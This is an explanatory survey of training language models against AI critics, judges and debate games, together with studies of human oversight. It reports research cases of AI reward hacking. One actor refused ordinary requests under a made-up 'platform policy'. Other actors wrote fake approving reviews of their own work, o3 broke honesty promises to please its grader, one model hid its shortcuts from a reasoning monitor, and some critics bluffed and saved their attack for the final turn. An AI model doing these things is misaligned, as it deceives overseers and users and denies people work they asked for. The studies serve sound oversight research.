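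### An actor that fooled the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that a reference judge can be badly misleading. They chose gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and had it score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some immediately and some after reasoning. Each Qwen3 judge graded actors with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 updates, while the gold-standard judge separately scored the actors on 1,000 other requests.

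Most actors trained with judges that did not reason eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even those with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then rose sharply. But when the researchers read the answers of the best-scoring actor, which had started as Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked.

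In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The actor refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then inserted a marker suggesting its answer had ended, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the actor used the same strategy in all of them.

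The gold-standard judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because the team had seen similar ones in early tests. Further changes aimed at this strategy did not help. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the actor scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Actors trained from other models did much worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

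Tests on fixed answers did not predict which judge would train the better actor. In those tests, the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet only training with the reasoning judge produced an actor that the gold-standard judge rated highly.

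The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Actors trained with judges that learned to reason without this imitation continued to get low gold-standard scores. The imitation may have passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that answers that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. But the same trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, so the weakness was not unique to the gold-standard judge.

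### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond individual tricks, an actor might also learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, an actor that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task.

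The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is how much the model's behavior follows the grader's supposed preference:

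$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer the opposite}) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite},\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that use style $f$. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. To validate the method, the researchers applied it to models that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

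They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed little.

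One test involved more than coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

In the first column, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, so the late version usually acted against what it had learned about its developer's wishes. This choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

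These experiments suggest that an actor's good behavior under a critic may depend on what the actor believes the critic rewards. Such an actor could behave differently once it believes no one is grading it. The experiments don't show that training with a critic model in particular causes reward-seeking.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

Some developers use a second critic, or *monitor*, to penalize cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives this creates. If breaking a rule raises the actor's expected reward by $g$, and the monitor catches the violation with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty $c$, breaking the rule pays whenever

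$$g > d\,c$$

Suppose a shortcut is worth 0.5 and the penalty for being caught is 2. If the monitor catches 30% of shortcuts, the expected penalty is 0.6, and the actor does better by following the rule. If the actor learns to hide its shortcuts and the monitor catches only 20%, the expected penalty falls to 0.4, and the actor does better by taking them. Baum concludes that more training can make an actor less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

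Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which this seems to have happened. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also acted by accident on the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

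If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

### What to watch during training

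The most useful precaution is to look for false approvals by checking a random sample of the answers the critic approved, using something other than the critic. A small sample is enough if the aim is only to notice a problem. If a tenth of the approved answers are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The checks also need to be frequent, because in Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment the grader was approving almost every wrong answer by about update 50.

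The check should not share the critic's weaknesses. An answer key or a set of tests is best where one exists. A second language model is a weaker safeguard, as Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge showed, so a person should also read some of the answers. In that study, reading a few of the actor's answers would have revealed that it was refusing ordinary requests.

Some warning signs cost almost nothing to track:

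- **The critic's scores rise but accuracy on the checked sample does not.** The actor is probably exploiting the critic.
- **The critic approves every answer in most groups.** Either the actor has mastered the task or it has found something that always earns approval.
- **Scores jump after a long period of slow progress.** Liu and colleagues' actor improved this way when it discovered its trick.
- **A phrase, a format or refusals become much more common.** The developer can compare the accuracy of checked answers with and without the new feature, which gives a rough estimate of its conditional advantage.

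A developer who also monitors the actor's reasoning should keep the monitoring results out of the reward. Otherwise, a drop in suspicious reasoning could just mean that the actor has stopped writing it down.

Finding a problem early makes it easier to fix. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate grader for one update in ten prevented most of the damage in the cases that had leveled off, but the case that had collapsed required it for every second update. Even then, the actors usually kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

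## Training the critic and the actor against each other

An actor that trains against a fixed critic tends to find the critic's weaknesses. A developer can train the critic at the same time, so that it learns to catch whatever the actor has started doing. In the simplest version, the two play a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The critic gains when it shows that an answer is wrong, and the actor gains otherwise.

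The actor may end its wrong answer of 45 km/h with "I have double-checked this result." The critic loses reward whenever it misses an error like this, so training pushes it to work out the travel times instead of trusting the actor's claim. Once the critic does this, the claim no longer increases the actor's reward, and the actor's best strategy is to give the correct answer, 40 km/h.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of training. In that proposal, two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tried it with language models, which argued for assigned answers to reading questions. Half the time, the assigned answer was wrong. In the newer experiments,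 the actor chooses its own answer, so researchers can measure whether its answers improve.

### Validators and judges

The outcome of the game depends on who decides whether the critic has shown an answer to be wrong. If a validator checks the critic's claim, for instance by running a program on the input that the critic says will break it, the critic gets no reward for inventing an error.

If a judge decides after reading the critique, an invented error earns the critic as much as a real one whenever the judge believes it. The critic can therefore raise its reward by getting better at either finding errors or persuading the judge. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied could agree with the actor, but a critic in a zero-sum game loses by agreeing, even when the answer is right.

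### RLAC: a game with a validator

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) sets up the first kind of game for tasks where an answer must meet many requirements at once. For example, every fact in a biography should be true, and a program should handle every possible input. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to request $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. The answer is fully correct only if the smallest value of $R(s,a,c)$ across all requirements is 1.

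Checking every requirement can be expensive, and for programs it is impossible. RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic) therefore trains a critic to look for a requirement that the answer fails:

$$\max_{\text{actor}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

The actor chooses $a$ to make the average as high as possible, and the critic chooses $c$ to make it as low as possible. If the critic always found a failure when there was one, this would be equivalent to checking everything. A real critic misses some failures, and the actor gets credit for those answers.

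For biographies, each round of training went as follows:

1. The actor wrote ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic named a sentence and a claim in it that it thought was false. The basic method uses one such proposal per answer, but in this experiment the critic made four.
3. The validator confirmed that the claim really was in that sentence, so the critic could not win by misquoting. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia.
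4. DPO trained the actor on pairs of biographies, one that had passed the checks and one that had failed.
5. DPO also trained the critic on pairs of proposals, one that had exposed a real error and one that had not.

The researchers compared RLAC with a method that checks every fact and with training on a fixed reward model. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

| | True facts | False facts | Share true | Checks in training |
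|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than checking every fact, because a biography of this length contains about 30 facts and the critic picked out only four. This reduction is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, since RLAC's biographies contained slightly fewer true facts as well as fewer false ones, and the test covered only 50 people. RLAC still scored higher when the researchers repeated the experiment three times with a smaller model (0.831 against 0.793 on average). However, the same tool served as the validator and measured the final score, so readers cannot tell from the score whether the actor had learned to exploit the tool's mistakes.

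The critic improved during training. One biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud stated that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The untrained critic objected to the true claim that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead flagged the claim about the mosque, which was false because the prayer took place in a church hall.

The method depends on a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training lowered a 4-billion-parameter actor's score from 0.619 to 0.607.

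For programs, the critic proposed an input, and the validator ran both the actor's program and a reference solution on it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed the original tests. Training that model on 2,000 problems raised its average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6. With reference solutions by GPT-4o instead, the score rose to 56.5. A method that used fixed tests and about 22,000 problems reached 55.9.

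### DeepMind's debate experiment

Most work that developers would like to supervise has no such validator. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a game in which a judge decides the outcome. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as rewards. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

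The researchers kept the judge's weights fixed to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of a more capable one. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself, slightly more than the actor at first, but the actor soon overtook it.

The problems were competition-style mathematics. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. One model played both roles, with different instructions for each. It wrote a solution as the actor, then read the solution and wrote a short critique as the critic. It could reason privately before writing in either role.

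The judge then read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted on whether the final answer was right. It did this eight times for each solution. The actor's reward was $r$, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was $1-r$. With six votes out of eight, the actor got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers trained an actor on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the answer key:

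| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-point difference is small and comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate was really better, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

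After accuracy peaked, the actor trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training. This matters more than the peak itself because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that keeps accuracy steady is therefore much safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

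Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers made each update four times smaller, and only half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. Slower learning doesn't fully explain the stability, because accuracy with the critic had already leveled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterward. But the researchers don't report a run with equally small updates and no critic, which would show how much of the benefit came from the critique.

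### How the actor fooled the judge without a critic

In the runs without a critic, the actor learned to write imaginary reviews approving its own solutions, posing as the judge or as the critic it had been instructed to expect. About 90% of its answers contained such reviews by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The actor also used an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

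In one problem, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the letters left after lunch.

The actor assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The actor's solution then described a review by the critic, whom the experiment calls Bob. It said "Bob can't find flaws" and added "Easy win." The judge repeated the actor's argument and approved the answer.

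The judge's written evaluations also became less careful as training went on, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500, although its weights stayed the same. Its Matthews coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts matched the truth, fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

Learning to fool the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. The actor got noticeably more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones when the reward came from the answer key, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that works on a language model works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the actor could learn to use a trick on all problems even if it is rewarded on only a few.

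Two simpler remedies failed to stop the actor from exploiting the judge. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of grading one, the actor learned to exploit it even faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the actor eventually exploited the judge more severely.

### What the critic learned

When trained against a critic, the actor stopped writing imaginary reviews, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Some of the critiques were what the researchers had hoped for. In one case, the actor had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers, and it used the lowest value that one condition seemed to allow for a sum. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that sum. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

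But the critic also learned to attack solutions that were right. In its usual instructions, the researchers called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything, because conceding reduced its reward. Telling it instead to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution led to the same behavior, so the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

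The trained critic pointed out steps that the actor had skipped, and the judge found these complaints convincing. It also nitpicked the wording of problems, such as by asking whether a number was meant to be real or complex. These objections occasionally won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. The judge could sometimes tell when the critic was bluffing. In one case, the critic called a correct solution contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra and approved it.

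A weaker judge was easier to deceive. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the actor had misread the problem, and stressed its accusations with bold type and capital letters. Its valid complaints were mostly about copying mistakes.

With the weaker judge, accuracy held up best when the actor could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. When it could reply, the actor became almost as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The replies were not examples of good argument, however, since the actor also began using capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. With the stronger judge, letting the actor reply made no difference in early tests.

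The critiques also needed a length limit. In early experiments without one, they grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The actor's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the experiment, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. An actor that loses whatever it writes gets no more reward for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

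Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the actor's accuracy remained stable. The researchers expect a critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also acknowledge that a word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

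The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early, so the researchers tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They kept the actor fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. One experiment rewarded the critic for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and the other rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique.

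The critic learned to classify solutions well, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. The two rewards are not directly comparable, since persuading the judge depends on a second model that can also make mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the critic could often tell right answers from wrong ones but could not write a critique that persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its initial assessment too rarely.

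This result is discouraging for debate, which relies on the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, so that a critic trained to win will learn to be right. Here, even a critic rewarded only for leading the judge to the truth made slow progress. An ordinary debate critic never earns reward for defending a correct answer, so it has even less incentive to help the judge.

### A critic that saved its attack for last

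In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a critic overpower its judge more completely. Their actor and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The problems were harder ones from the MATH benchmark. In the shorter game, the critic replied once to the actor's solution. In the longer game, the actor then answered the critique, and the critic replied a final time.

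The actor's accuracy rose during training in both games. It ended higher than the accuracy of an actor trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and lower than that of an actor trained on the answer key. But after about 50 updates of the longer game, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer game, it also learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, which gave the actor nothing to rebut, and then declare the solution wrong in the final turn. The researchers call this a *back-stab*. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself served as the judge, the same pattern developed more slowly and was less extreme.

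Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains by getting a solution rejected and always speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic when the actor can show that a complaint is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They have not shown that either change would work, and they worry that preventing one trick may just lead the critic to another.

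These results come from one training run of each type, and the researchers had put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which left little room for improvement. Their own judge held up better, possibly because it was stronger relative to the critic or because the word limit restrained the critic.

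### How much does training the critic add?

An actor may benefit from having a critic even if the critic never learns. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of improving it, without training any models. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged each solution with each of its critiques.

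The researchers then imitated training by selection. To imitate a better-trained critic, they picked the critique that lowered the judge's score the most out of a sample of $m$. To imitate a better-trained actor, they picked the solution that kept the highest score out of a sample of $n$:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i \le m} J(a, c_i)\Big], \qquad \text{choose the } a \text{ with the highest } V(a)$$

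Here $J(a,c)$ is the judge's estimate, after reading critique $c$, of the probability that solution $a$ is correct. A larger $m$ or $n$ means more training.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, even with an ordinary critique ($m=1$). Picking the harshest of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest helped noticeably only on programming problems with a rebuttal.

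The effect varied between problems, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming problems, the harshest critiques helped because they contained worked counterexamples. On another, no critique contained a valid counterexample, and picking the harshest made the results worse.

A counterexample can persuade a judge even if it contains a mistake. In an example from the post, a program used a guessed formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a center with two points attached, the formula gives 6. One critique miscalculated the true value as 6 and so found no error in this case. A harsher critique also got the true value wrong, giving it as 4, but the judge's estimated probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

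The true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other. The harsher critique gave an input that does break the program, but supported it with a false calculation, which the judge accepted. In RLAC, the critic supplies only the input and the validator works out the correct output, so this error could not have occurred.

Other evidence suggests that training the critic does matter. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that fixed critics did no better than having no critic at all. Wu and colleagues froze RLAC's critic and compared the resulting biographies:

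| | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher score, but only because the actor wrote fewer facts of both kinds. In the programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the actor learned which tests to expect. A trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final programs scored 92.1% and 93.3% on a benchmark of 164 problems, a difference of only two problems.

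These results may be compatible. Gould and colleagues selected among solutions to one problem at a time, so their method could not produce an actor that learns a trick on some problems and uses it on all of them. That is the main danger of a fixed critic, and it appears only with repeated training. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for choosing among answers or for a short training run, while a longer run may require one that adapts. Gould and colleagues call their result on critic training inconclusive because it is based on only 28 problems.

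### Is a dishonest critic acceptable?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it mostly doesn't matter if the critic lies, because after training the developer keeps only the actor's first answer and discards the critique. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, whatever the truth. The actor then has to write solutions that hold up against the strongest criticism, and a wrong solution should usually be easier to criticize than a right one.

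Whether this works depends, as with any grader, on the gap between how often the judge approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones. Suppose three critics have these effects on a judge:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest critic | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| Critic that often bluffs | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Critic that nearly always wins | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

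Although the bluffing critic causes many correct answers to be rejected, the actor gains as much from a correct answer as it would with the honest critic. But if a critic nearly always wins, the actor gains almost nothing from a correct answer.

The experiments are consistent with this picture. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the actor kept improving while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also told the actor to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. With the weaker judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. The actor still learned to ignore its instructions, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate. But when the critic had no word limit, the gap presumably closed, and accuracy collapsed.

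A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable up to a point, but a developer may not know where that point is. In mathematics, the researchers could see the collapse because they had an answer key. On open-ended research or questions of judgment, where they most want to use debate, they could not tell from the actor's reward and the critic's win rate alone whether the judge still favored correct answers.

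The argument also depends on the developer being able to discard the critic. In DeepMind's experiment the actor and the critic were the same network, so the training that rewarded bluffing and false quotations changed the weights of the model the developer would deploy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves warn that a model rewarded for cheating may become more willing to cheat in general. The same could apply to a model rewarded for lying as a critic, but the experiment did not test for this. Separate networks would reduce the risk but need twice the memory.

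Finally, developers may want to keep the critic after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a developer could sometimes run the full debate then, to catch bad behavior by the deployed model. The critic's honesty matters a lot for this use, because a critic that objects to everything doesn't tell the developer which answers are bad. The two roles might also cooperate to fool the judge if the model were already misaligned, and debate is informative only when both sides are trying to win.

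## Giving the critique to a person or back to the actor

A developer who keeps a critic after training has to decide whether to give its critiques to a person or back to the actor. A person can read the critique before accepting or rejecting the answer, or the actor can use it to revise the answer.

### People who have already seen the answer

Suppose someone gets an answer of 45 km/h from the actor and then reads a critique that gives 40 km/h. They may trust the answer because the actor is usually right, trust the critique because it sounds careful, or check by working out the travel times. Only someone who checks adds anything to what the two models provided. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT did some checking, but they were programmers reading short pieces of code.

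*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) seemed to show that people can oversee a model in areas they know less well. People who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 conversational turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who took no turns were the most accurate. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

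That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. If a person knows 30 of 100 answers and the model gets 70% of any set right, together they get $30 + 0.7 \times 70 = 79$. That is nine more than the model gets alone, and all nine are on questions the person could have answered alone. On questions too hard for the person, the person just accepts the model's answer.

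The transcripts don't prove this explanation. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so wrong answers would be more common after long conversations even if talking helped. On questions about long stories, conversation length made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Others, who also read the model's arguments for both choices, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

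People had more time in the second experiment. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each choice was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to test its answer.

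The suggestions did not help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them, and the difference was not significant. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. If they had weighed the evidence correctly, researching a wrong answer should have made them less confident in it on average. Many participants seem to have treated not finding a contradiction as confirmation. One who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding nothing in 20 minutes is weak evidence, especially when GPT-4's guidance was poor. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

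People's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were not completely gullible. But the suggestions made them slightly more doubtful of right answers and no more doubtful of wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of AI help on human evaluators without expertise in the subjects. Neither kind was a critique that named a specific error, and neither led to better results than simply accepting the model's answer. The researchers recommend comparing any such method with that baseline, but they do not conclude that AI help for evaluators is hopeless. Experts might do better with it, as might people judging easier questions or following a longer debate.

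### What to show the person

People may defer less to a model when they aren't shown its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. People then judged 280 sentences the fact-checker had been unsure about, with different groups seeing different parts of its output.

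When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations didn't lower accuracy (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people). People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A critic might therefore do less harm if it showed the disputed passage and the evidence before its verdict, though the study didn't test critiques.

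In a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the full output, with the verdict and a confidence score, made people less accurate than they were with no help.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Majority votes by these people were right 61.7% of the time, about the same as the 62.5% for unaided people. But on questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

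With a second kind of help, in which Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of them, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. Still, a human overseer is most valuable when the model is wrong, and people with help did worse in those cases.

People may also defer to the critique. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but if sharing a critique does make people's ratings more similar, their agreement is weaker evidence that the critique is right. Two of the model judges that Elasky and colleagues studied also checked less when a critic was present.

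### When the actor revises

An actor that reads a critique may fix a real error, ignore it, or abandon a right answer. Comparing its answers before and after gives four possible transitions:

| | Right afterward | Wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | Kept | Spoiled |
| **Wrong at first** | Repaired | Still wrong |

Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the actor repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

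$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Suppose the actor starts at 70% accuracy and, after a round of criticism, corrects 30% of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right ones wrong. It gains $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9$ percentage points and loses $0.7 \times 0.1 = 7$, so its accuracy rises by 2 points. If it makes 15% of its right answers wrong, it loses 10.5 points and its accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

A round of criticism therefore helps only if

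$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

With the first pair of rates, the limit is 75%. An actor that starts at 50% accuracy gains 10 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 6. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the condition becomes stricter as actors get more accurate. At 95% accuracy, an actor that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers ends up less accurate even if it repairs every error.

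Applying the same expression repeatedly gives the accuracy after many rounds. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves toward $r/(r+d)$ from above or below, a limit that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for individual questions. In the example, an actor that starts at 70% rises to 72%, then 73.2%, and approaches 75%. An actor that starts at 90% falls toward 75%.

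In practice the rates vary, and better actors may make errors that are harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of reflection, while a DeepSeek model stopped at about 20% after one round. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to fix than a wrong approach. A stronger actor would then need a higher ratio of repairs to damage, even though its errors would be harder to repair.

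The rates also depend on what the actor reads. Reitich had models answer 500 arithmetic problems, then answer them again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, because it repaired 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's solutions, with 263 answers repaired and 10 spoiled. The models read solutions rather than critiques, but either can mislead an actor.

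In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models reconsider their own answers on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the largest gains, going from 17.4% to 43.0% on school-level word problems, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. An actor that started at 80% and repaired and spoiled answers at the same rates would have lost about 8 points. Llama's initial 17.4% is suspiciously low for this model, so some repairs may just be answers that it completed or formatted properly on the second try.

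The wording of the request mattered too. On a reading comprehension test, all five of Zhang's instructions to reconsider lowered average accuracy across 11 models. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, while more forceful requests to change the answer turned more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

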